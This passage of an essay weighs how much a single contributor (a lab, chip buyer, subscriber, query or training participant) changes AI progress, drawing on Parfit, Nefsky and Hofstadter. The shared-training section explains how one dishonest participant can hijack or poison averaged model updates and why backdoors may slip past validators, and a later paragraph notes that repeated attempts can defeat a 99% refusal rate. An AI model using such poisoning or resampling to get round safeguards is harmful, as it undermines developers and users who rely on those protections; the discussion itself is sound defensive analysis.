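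One of the commenters on LessWrong put the case for taking part in numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. As it stands, this is the argument of George's colleague, that a worse chemist would take the job, and it holds everyone else's conduct fixed. Responses add one term. Let *p* be Anthropic's chance of being the developer that matters, and let *x* be the number of percentage points by which its participation changes the odds of success for every developer, itself included. Taking part then changes the overall chance of success by

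*p* × 20 + *x* points.

If *p* is one half, participation is worth 10 points before other companies respond. If it also makes the race more reckless, it is still beneficial when everyone's odds fall by 5 points, but harmful when they fall by 15. If *p* is one quarter, any loss greater than 5 points makes it harmful. Amodei thinks *x* is positive because other companies adopt Anthropic's good practices, while Mowshowitz thinks it is negative because they also match its pace. The two could fully agree on how careful Anthropic is and still disagree about whether it should exist.

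The historical evidence suggests that both effects are real, but not that they are equally large. ChatGPT and R1 led competitors to speed up products that affected millions of people. The best-documented case of a competitor copying a precaution involves a promise about evaluators. A negative *x* therefore seems somewhat more likely for a company that releases frontier models, but this judgment is weak because better safety methods could bring large gains that are less visible.

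Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would prefer developers to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by one country can succeed only if it leads the other to slow down too. If negotiations failed, they would have developers resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

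Someone can accept Amodei's case for joining the race without accepting that Anthropic should lead it. He says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz uses this point to argue that a company in second place could still set an example on safety while doing less to push the frontier forward. Joining and leading therefore need separate estimates of *x*. A developer that justifies releasing its newest and most capable model by citing its influence on industry norms has to show how much of that influence it would lose by releasing the model a few months later.

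## One contributor's share of computing power

The negligible-contribution argument is strongest for someone who buys a single AI chip or pays for a chatbot, because that person, unlike a leading laboratory, almost certainly can't change what other laboratories do. Computing power also comes in small units that do roughly the same work wherever they are, and the total is close to a simple sum. This makes it the closest match in AI to the first row of the pond table, where every can kills 100 fish and a can's share of the solvent matches its share of the harm.

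### From a share to a date

As long as total computing power keeps growing, adding a little more only makes things that would have happened anyway happen sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast the total is growing.

Suppose that world capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, and that a contributor makes it larger by a proportion *x* at every date. A level that capacity would have reached after *t* years now arrives Δ years early. At that earlier date the extra capacity exactly makes up for the missing growth:

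(1 + *x*) × *g*^(*t* − Δ) = *g*^*t*, so Δ = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*g*).

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total of all chips ever sold settles into the same rate, so 2.5 can serve as *g*. Then 1% more capacity brings every later level forward by

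ln(1.01) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.0109 years, or about 4 days.

Adding one part in ten million to the world's capacity would bring everything forward by 3.4 seconds. Doubling capacity (*x* = 1) would bring everything forward by nine months, which is the doubling time.

These effects add up almost perfectly. A million contributors who each supply a ten-millionth of capacity raise it by 10%, which is worth 38 days. Adding up their individual effects of 3.4 seconds gives about 40 days. Each contributor changes the date by a few seconds, so none of them can truthfully claim to have changed nothing, as each person around the five-can pond can.

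A single chip is a slightly different case, because its share shrinks as others buy more. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI put the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. One more H100 would have made the total reach a slightly higher level at most 2.3 seconds sooner. A year later, if its owner bought nothing else, the same chip would make a difference of less than a second.

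The formula treats chips as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts other chips into H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak, so a Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. But chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and networking, which affects what they are good for. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Location also matters, because a million chips spread across a million homes can't train a model the way they could in one data centre.

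### What happens to the other buyers

The formula also assumes that a purchase adds to the total. When chip factories already sell everything they can make, an extra buyer adds nothing at first and leaves someone else with fewer chips, which is another case of replaceability. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so a tight market is a realistic assumption.

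If a fraction φ of a purchase ends up as extra capacity, the shift for a small buyer is about φ*x* / ln(*g*). If φ is one tenth, buying a ten-millionth of capacity causes a shift of a third of a second. φ could also exceed 1, because strong demand raises prices and profits, which leads suppliers to build factories they would not otherwise build. Factories come in large units, like the butcher's crates, but on average φ might be 2 or even 5. Turning 3.4 seconds into a day would take a φ of about 25,000, and nothing about the chip market suggests a multiplier that large.

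Displacement matters more for large buyers, because it matters who loses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Suppose they held a quarter of it and bought another 1% of the world total away from banks and advertisers. World capacity would not change at all, but theirs would rise by 4%. Epoch AI's figures for spending on computing power show OpenAI's growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If capacity at these companies grows at similar rates, that 4% is worth

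ln(1.04) / ln(4) ≈ 10 days to ln(1.04) / ln(3) ≈ 13 days.

A transaction that doesn't change total computing power can therefore bring frontier AI forward by more than the formula gives for a real 1% increase in that total. Anyone using the formula has to decide whose computing power it refers to.

### Better algorithms

Most people who care about these dates care about what AI can do, which depends only partly on computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models released years apart. They then combined this scale with data on training. According to Epoch AI's summary, they found that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

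If algorithms improve sixfold a year while computing power grows 2.5-fold, their combined effect is the same as computing power growing 15-fold a year. A given addition of computing power then saves less time, because the rest of the field would have caught up sooner. The table also includes Emberson's estimate, from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

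| What grows | Factor per year | 1% more brings a level forward by | One ten-millionth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 | 4.0 days | 3.4 seconds |
| Total capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 | 3.0 days | 2.6 seconds |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 2.4 days | 2.1 seconds |
| Chips and algorithms together | 15 | 1.3 days | 1.2 seconds |

The last row assumes that algorithms would improve at the same speed whatever happened to computing power. That is doubtful, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

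(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

With 1% more research computing power and the same labour, software improves about 0.45% faster. This gain accumulates from zero, so the total shift from 1% more computing power grows from 1.3 days at the start to about 2.4 days after one year and about 3.5 after two. If AI systems do much of the research labour, extra chips also add labour, and the shift grows faster. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should focus more on the computing power used for research.

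In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with figures on how well Anthropic's successive models predict text straight after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, but he still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A contributor's share of one training run may therefore be a poor guide to that contributor's effect on progress.

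The small buyer's contribution remains insignificant after any of these corrections, because they only raise or lower an initial estimate of a few seconds by a factor of three or ten.

### One subscription

Someone who pays $20 a month for Claude gives Anthropic $240 a year. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a *Financial Times* figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. The subscriber's share of that revenue is about 3.7 parts in a billion.

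Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Assume, generously to the subscriber's importance, that losing $240 of revenue would shrink Anthropic's computing power in the same proportion. With fourfold growth, the subscription brings the company's own schedule forward by

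3.7 × 10⁻⁹ / ln(4) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ years, or about a twelfth of a second.

For OpenAI, which has less revenue and slower growth, the same subscription moves the schedule by about a sixth of a second. Anthropic told investors that 6,000 of its customers spend at least $100,000 a year. One customer who spends exactly that much moves the schedule by 35 seconds.

It is uncertain whether a subscription increases or reduces the computing power available for research. A subscriber also uses computing power, and a heavy user may cost more to serve than the subscription brings in. If chips are scarce, every answer the company generates for that user takes some capacity away from research. But growing revenue also attracts loans and investment. If each dollar of revenue attracted another five dollars of investment, the twelfth of a second would become half a second.

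So premise 2 holds for a subscription about as well as it holds anywhere. Premise 3 still needs its own defence, because the stakes may be large even when the time is only a twelfth of a second. Suppose that one more year to prepare would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one percentage point. Losing a year would then mean 80 million more expected deaths, and losing a twelfth of a second (2.7 × 10⁻⁹ years) would mean about 0.2 more. If instead advanced AI will prevent six million deaths a year, bringing it forward by a twelfth of a second would save about 0.016 lives.

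Neither number deserves much weight, because both rest on invented stakes and on the generous assumption that revenue turns into research in full.

### One query

The argument works better for electricity, because a single query has a small effect in absolute terms, not just relative to the total. According to a July 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in 10 seconds, which is 2.8 watt-hours for a 1,000-watt oven. In May 2025, Google measured a far lower figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, including energy for cooling and idle machines.

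Someone who asks 50 questions a day therefore uses at most 0.14 kilowatt-hours, or about half a percent of what an average American household consumes daily. With Google's figure, the total would be less than a tenth of that. A person who wants to save electricity can do far more by adjusting the heating, regardless of how many other people use chatbots.

AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the power use of New York State. If the draw is 30 gigawatts, a query at the 2.8 watt-hour limit uses about four trillionths of one day's consumption. That small ratio is not a reason to ignore the query, because it would be just as small if each query used enough energy to boil a bathtub of water and the total were large enough.

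The watt-hour figure is an average that spreads the electricity used by idle machines over all queries. One more query to a server that is already running may add less than this, though over several years it could add more if growing demand leads to new data centres. The figure also describes a single chat query, which is no longer a good unit for what many people ask AI to do. An AI agent that works on a programming task for hours may call a model thousands of times, and 2,000 calls at the microwave limit would take 5.6 kilowatt-hours, a fifth of that household's daily use.

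### One participant in a shared training run

A small contributor can do little harm if they can only vary how much computing power they supply. They can do much more if they also supply the results of their computation, because a result can be wrong by any amount.

Some groups train models on computers scattered across the internet. In the simplest arrangement, each participant works out how its portion of the data would adjust the model's parameters and sends in the adjustment, and the organizer applies the average. Take one parameter and ten participants. Nine of them honestly send 1, and the tenth sends −19:

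(9 × 1 − 19) / 10 = −1.

The model now moves in the opposite direction to the one that nine of the ten participants found. The tenth could have produced any other result *u* by sending 10*u* − 9. The median of the ten values is still 1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Stainer proved the general version in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). Suppose an organizer combines the participants' adjustments *V*₁ to *V*ₙ by giving each a fixed weight λ that isn't zero and adding them up. A single participant who knows what the others sent can force any result *U* by sending

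*V*ₙ = (*U* − λ₁*V*₁ − … − λₙ₋₁*V*ₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The attacker's value cancels out everything the honest participants contributed. Making the attacker's weight λₙ smaller doesn't help, because the attacker just sends a larger value. One attacker in a group of a thousand therefore has complete control of the result with only a thousandth of the share. An attacker who can't see the others' values can't control the result as precisely, but can still ruin the model by sending an enormous number.

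Their remedy, called Krum, picks one adjustment that lies close to most of the others. If at most *f* of the *n* participants are dishonest, Krum adds up the squared distances from each adjustment to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the adjustment with the lowest total. In the example, with *f* = 1, an honest value scores 0 and the dishonest one scores 7 × 20² = 2,800. The guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2.

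Limiting the size of each value works in a similar way. If the organizer cuts values off at 2 and −2, the tenth participant can lower the average only from 1 to 0.7. Developers use the same clipping for differential privacy, and it has a similar drawback here. If nine participants send 0 and the tenth honestly sends 10 because it alone has text in a rare language, the average is 1 and the model learns a little of the language. With the median, which is 0, the model would learn nothing, because a rule that ignores outliers treats the only participant with relevant data the same way as an attacker.

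Such rules aren't a complete defence against attackers either. Baruch and colleagues showed in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that dishonest participants can do damage while staying within the normal spread of honest values, by all pushing slightly in the same direction.

More recent projects check the work itself. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, partly on computers it didn't control. These computers only generated answers for the model to learn from, while trusted machines calculated the adjustments to the model. Each contributor also sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which let Prime Intellect check that the contributor had run the right model.

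Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, went further and accepted adjustments from anyone with suitable hardware. Its validators applied each participant's adjustment and measured whether the model then predicted sample text better. To catch people who copied others' work, they also compared the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. This kind of check should stop the participant who sends −19. It would be less likely to catch a backdoor, because ordinary text doesn't trigger it.

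These runs are still small. A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

That is about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations. Most recent Claude models used less than 10²⁶, so the gap to the frontier may be smaller than 200-fold in operations, though Anthropic probably gets more capability from each operation.

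### A tenth of a percent in the law

Legislators have set thresholds for computing power, which has no natural ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each one they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

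If a developer in Europe has used 9.99 × 10²⁴ operations and trains its model for 0.2% longer, the total becomes 1.001 × 10²⁵ and the developer acquires the full set of duties, although the model is practically the same. At sixfold progress a year, better algorithms produce a 0.2% gain in about ten hours.

Premise 2 holds here for the model's abilities but not for the developer's obligations. Unlike the butcher's customer, the developer knows its total and can choose which side of the threshold to be on, so it doesn't need an expected-value calculation. Leaving out any 0.2% of the computing power, not just the last, would have kept the total below the threshold.

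Both laws make the cutoff somewhat less sharp. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The Commission's guidelines also set one threshold as a share of computation. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Under California's revenue test, one customer could in principle decide a company's status. If a company's revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere between $400 million and $600 million, a $240 subscription has about a 1 in 830,000 chance of carrying it past $500 million.

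A fixed line also drifts away from the capabilities it was meant to catch. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁵ after

ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he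 believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

A different measure would not remove the problem. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no drawback, for instance by changing how the size of the training steps shrinks towards the end of a run.

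That last objection applies to any sharp limit that a developer can see coming. When a tiny change in a number brings a large change in duties, a company has a reason to focus on keeping the number under the limit. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by phasing duties in over a range, which would make the legal response function more like the smooth one for chips. But developers would then find it harder to know what the law requires at any given point.

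## Judging an act by what everyone does together

A subscriber can accept that one Claude subscription moves Anthropic's schedule by a twelfth of a second and still doubt that a single subscription is the right thing to judge, since millions of subscriptions together pay for data centres. This is an objection to premise 3, the step from a small effect to little reason to act or refrain. An act might have a tiny effect, or none, and still be wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts.

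### Parfit's five mistakes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defends this view by describing five mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics. One is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose a flood has trapped 100 miners, and four people can lift them out. If four are already on their way, a fifth person who could save ten others elsewhere should obviously save the ten. But if each rescuer gets an equal share of the credit, joining the rescue would count as saving 100 / 5 = 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten.

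Counting shares can also make a person's contribution look too small. If only four people can reach the platform, each one's share is 25 lives, so someone who could save 50 others alone would seem to do more good by leaving. But if they left, the 100 miners would die. Parfit therefore measures what a person does by the marginal effect, which is zero in the first rescue and 100 lives in the second.

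A second mistake is to assume that an act can be wrong only because of its own marginal effect. Parfit argues that even if an act harms nobody by itself, it can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference given what the other does. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

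The remaining mistakes are to ignore tiny chances, very small effects and imperceptible effects, even when they involve very many people. A driver who delays 1,000 other commuters by two seconds each wastes 33 minutes of their time in total, though none of them would complain.

Parfit's best-known example is the Harmless Torturers. At first, each of 1,000 torturers had one victim and turned a switch 1,000 times. The victim could not feel the difference made by any single turn, but was in severe pain by the end. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the 1,000 victims. Each victim still gets 1,000 turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks each of them acts as wrongly as before.

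Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. If pain can get worse without the victim noticing, each torturer adds a thousandth of the severe pain to each of 1,000 people, which is as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. If it can't, no torturer individually harms anyone, but each still acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together harms the victims.

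Parfit's Single Torturer case separates these explanations. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in natural pain about as severe as 500 turns of the switch would cause. He presses his button, which has the same effect as the 501st turn on a normal day. By the first explanation, this is as bad as pressing it when his colleagues press theirs. Parfit is inclined to agree, but he knows that many people don't, so he prefers to appeal to what the group does together.

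The first explanation is enough for a subscription or a chip. Their effects on computing power add up almost perfectly, so anyone who cares about the total has reason to care about each part. The appeal to a group is needed more when harm is overdetermined and the marginal effects add up to nothing.

### Who belongs to the group

Parfit needs a way to stop the group from growing to include everyone. The gunmen's victim would also have survived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire did nothing wrong. So Parfit counts only the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently.

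He tests this with a case in which X tricks someone into drinking a deadly poison, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it takes effect. The victim would have lived only if both had acted differently, so they harm him together. In another version, Y kills the victim as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else. Y does this only because the poison is about to kill the victim anyway, so X alone is responsible.

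The same test applies to two AI companies that release models enabling the same attack. If the second company would have released its model anyway, the attack could have been prevented only if both had held back, so they cause the harm together. If the second company released its model only because the first had already made the attack possible, the first company alone is responsible. The test therefore favours a company that relaxes its safeguards only after a rival has done so. It also assumes that the second model adds no risk, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Finally, it depends on what the second company would otherwise have done, which outsiders can hardly check.

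The test can also fail to pick out a single group. When all ten people pour solvent into the five-can pond, the fish would have survived only if at least six had held back. Any six would do, so 210 groups qualify as the smallest. Parfit meets the same problem with five rescuers on a platform that needs four, and responds by considering what people know. Someone who brings a pint of water for thirsty men and finds the cart full has no reason to add it, because the group of helpers would then be too large.

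Parfit states that rule only for benefits. A matching rule for harms would excuse both gunmen if each knew the other was about to fire, since one shot is enough. Anyone who wants to condemn the tenth person at the pond needs a further reason to treat surplus harm differently from surplus help.

### Helping without making a difference

Belonging to a group may not be enough to give a person a reason to act. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has $5, another has $10 and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars together, and adding the quarter would bring their total to $15.25, which still buys only three. The third passer-by would become a participant in the purchase by adding the quarter, but Nefsky sees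 no moral reason to add it.

She also points out that if taking part were all that mattered, someone with a pint of water for the men in the desert could take part by giving a single drop. So the value of taking part can't explain why people should give the whole pint, and the men need enough people to do that.

Nefsky thinks a single pint can help, even though she denies that it has any chance of making the men feel better. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* sets out Nefsky's conditions for an act to help. The act must be able to be part of the cause of the outcome. When the person acts, it must also be possible that the outcome will occur, and possible that it will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in this way.

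Paying a parking meter to cover hours when parking is free fails this test, because nobody could get a ticket for not paying. Adding a pint to the cart passes while the men's relief is still in doubt, but fails if a reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anyone does. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, an earlier summary of her work, Nefsky concludes that people must help enough of the time but need not help at every opportunity.

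Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong answer when machines replace the other donors. Suppose a single mechanism will release either 9,999 pints or none. Relief could still succeed, or fail for lack of water, but adding one more pint seems pointless. Nefsky could reply that her conditions concern acts, and a mechanism doesn't act. That reply would also imply that a person has no reason to help when 9,999 separate mechanisms are each as likely as a human donor to release a pint, even if everyone else on Earth would die without the water.

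In another of Fanciullo's cases, the other people don't intend to give any water, but they may slip on a wet floor and spill theirs into the cart. Spilling is an act of sorts, so on Nefsky's account they seem to count the same as willing donors. Fanciullo suspects that if the identity of the others matters at all, it matters because of whether they intend to contribute.

The response function suggests a simpler reason why the single mechanism feels different. With a single mechanism, one more pint can only raise the total from 0 to 1 or from 9,999 to 10,000. With 9,999 separate mechanisms, it could complete any step in between. If Kagan and Hedden are right that some steps relieve thirst, the chance of completing one of those steps explains the difference without reference to acts or intentions. Nefsky rejects that premise, but Fanciullo's cases make her alternative look less secure.

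### When one choice is evidence about others

Parfit and Nefsky make moral claims about acts that combine. A separate argument concerns correlated choices, which others will probably make the same way because they reason or are built alike. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited 20 people to play a game by post. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all 19 others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, and two defectors earned $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing.

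Defecting pays more whatever the others do. But Hofstadter argued that equally rational people facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so they should compare only the cases where everyone makes the same choice. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects. He called this reasoning superrationality. Fourteen of the 20 players defected anyway and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

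Philosophers disagree about whether Hofstadter's reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory tells people to choose the act that would bring about the best results. One player's letter can't change another's, so if *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, defecting gains

(5*p* + 1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 1 + *p* dollars.

Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

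Critics of the evidential theory imagine a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. For someone who didn't know whether they had the gene, smoking would be evidence that they did, but giving it up would not protect them. Defenders can answer that people who notice their own craving already have this evidence, so their choice adds no more. They can also point out that among identical reasoners, cooperating reliably goes with a better result.

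The dispute between evidential and causal theorists affects how much a small input counts. Suppose one person's decision to cancel a subscription is evidence that 1,000 similar people will also cancel who otherwise would not. An evidential theorist can count all 1,001 cancellations, which would delay Anthropic by about 83 seconds instead of a twelfth of a second. A causal theorist counts only the person's own. Both theories count the responses of rival laboratories in a race, because those rivals see what a company does and react to it.

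The wrongdoing Parfit describes also has little to do with correlation. A torturer who knows that his 999 colleagues have already pressed their buttons learns nothing about them by pressing his own, but he still joins the group that causes the pain.

### When people ask "what if everyone did that?"

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested a third kind of reasoning in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020). They told participants about people fishing on a lake and a new hook that catches more fish. The lake can support a few people using the hook, but the fish will die out if many people use it. One man starts using it and the others don't.

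Participants judged him more harshly when many others would have liked to use the hook than when few would. His act did the same damage in both versions, so the damage can't explain the difference. Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern in children. They explain the pattern with a model in which people imagine what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the same felt free to do it.

This revised test improves on asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Parfit notes that nobody could sensibly want everyone to practise medicine, or want nobody to practise it. Becoming a doctor passes the revised test because most people don't want to be one. The experiments show how people judge such acts, but they don't show whether those judgments are right. If the man knows that the others will keep their old hooks, a consequentialist can say that his hook harms nobody and that the participants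 are mistaken, unless they object to his taking an advantage that the others deny themselves.

### A hundred and twenty permitted steps

Group reasoning is easiest to defend when everyone really does follow the same rule. Suppose a regulator lets AI developers release any system that raises the risk of catastrophe by no more than 1% over its current level. Ten developers each release one such system a month. Over a month, and then a year, the risk grows by factors of

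1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10 and 1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3.

A risk that started at 1% a year would end the year at 3.3%, even though all 120 releases passed a test of marginal risk. One developer alone would have raised it only to about 1.13%. If one of the ten developers had released nothing, the final risk would have been 2.9%, so each developer's releases together matter a good deal even when each one seems trivial.

Most of the trouble comes from the moving baseline. If each developer could add only 1% of the January level over the whole year, the risk would grow by 10% at most. To limit the total to 1%, a regulator would have to divide that allowance among the developers, because a rule that judges each release without counting the others can't cap the total.

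Parfit's example of a nuclear engineer shows that tiny risks can build up even when they don't grow. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. Ten reactors with 1,000 such components each would run that risk a million times in 100 days. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

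An engineer who approved each component because its own risk was negligible would have approved a probable disaster.

### One model in millions of conversations

Copies of an AI model come closer than any group of people to following one rule. They share the same weights, so a rule that looks harmless in one conversation can apply in millions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices".

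Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer. It wants Claude to be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could misuse the answer. Other tasks are acceptable even if most users mean harm, because those users could do little harm with the answer.

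Imagining many users doesn't always change the verdict. Let an answer do *b* units of good for an honest user and *H* units of harm when someone misuses it, and let *m* be the fraction of users who misuse it. If the effects simply add up, the value of answering *N* users is

*N* × [(1 − *m*)*b* − *mH*].

The number of users multiplies the result but can't change its sign. With *b* = 1, *m* = 1/1,000 and *H* = 5,000, answering loses about 4 units per conversation, whether there is one conversation or a million. A careful expected-value calculation for a single user gives the same conclusion. The thought experiment mainly keeps people from rounding a one-in-a-thousand chance down to zero.

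The number of copies matters more when their combined effect isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that nudging users towards one model's opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and that dishonesty which looks justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Anthropic also wants Claude to be cautious when it finds apparent evidence of fraud during a task, partly because the same error can recur across many conversations. If a forged document fools one copy, it will probably fool the rest, so asking ten copies to vote gives much less protection than asking ten people who make independent mistakes.

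Shared weights can also strengthen a refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that people have traditionally needed to seize power illegitimately. An officer may find another soldier to carry out an order that one has refused, but if one copy of a model refuses a request, the next will probably refuse it too. Copies sometimes respond differently because models sample their words at random. If a model refuses 99% of the time, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 18% chance that it complies at least once.

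Training changes the rule in every copy of a model, so Anthropic causes the whole pattern of answers and doesn't need to settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. The dispute arises only for a single copy in a single conversation, whose answer doesn't cause the other copies' answers but is strong evidence about them.

### When the group is a poor guide

Laboratories resemble one another much less than copies of a model do. In Hofstadter's game, even an evidential decision theorist should defect if the chance that another player makes the same choice is below 71%. Two companies may both slow down after the same accident, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, but that doesn't mean either one's next decision predicts the other's. A company that already knows its rival's decision learns nothing more about that decision from its own choice.

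Doing one's part in the best common plan can also make things worse when others won't do theirs. Parfit describes two people who get the best outcome if both choose one option, the second-best if both choose another, and a bad outcome if they choose differently. Someone who expects the other to choose the second-best option should do the same, unless they can persuade the other to switch. Parfit likewise condemns the torturers on the assumption that each believes enough others will take part.

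Parfit's remedy is a conditional promise, in which each person promises to act if everyone else promises the same. If they are all trustworthy, each has a reason to join, because the agreement takes effect only if all of them do. Parfit thinks unanimity is hard to get in large groups. A handful of frontier developers could reach it more easily than millions of subscribers, provided they could check that the others kept their word.

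Some acts are harmless because few people do them. Nefsky points out that if everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, people would die in the crush, but this gives nobody a reason to avoid the street on an ordinary day. A person who takes it can rely on others being elsewhere, but an AI model that gives directions to the whole city can't, because its copies might send everyone down that street at once.

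A shared rule can solve this by including chance. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, 20 people each receive an offer of a billion dollars, payable only if exactly one of them replies. If all of them reply, or none do, nobody gets anything. If each replies with a probability of one in twenty, the chance that exactly one does is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Copies of a navigation model could likewise choose at random among several good routes, so that they all follow the same rule without all giving the same directions.
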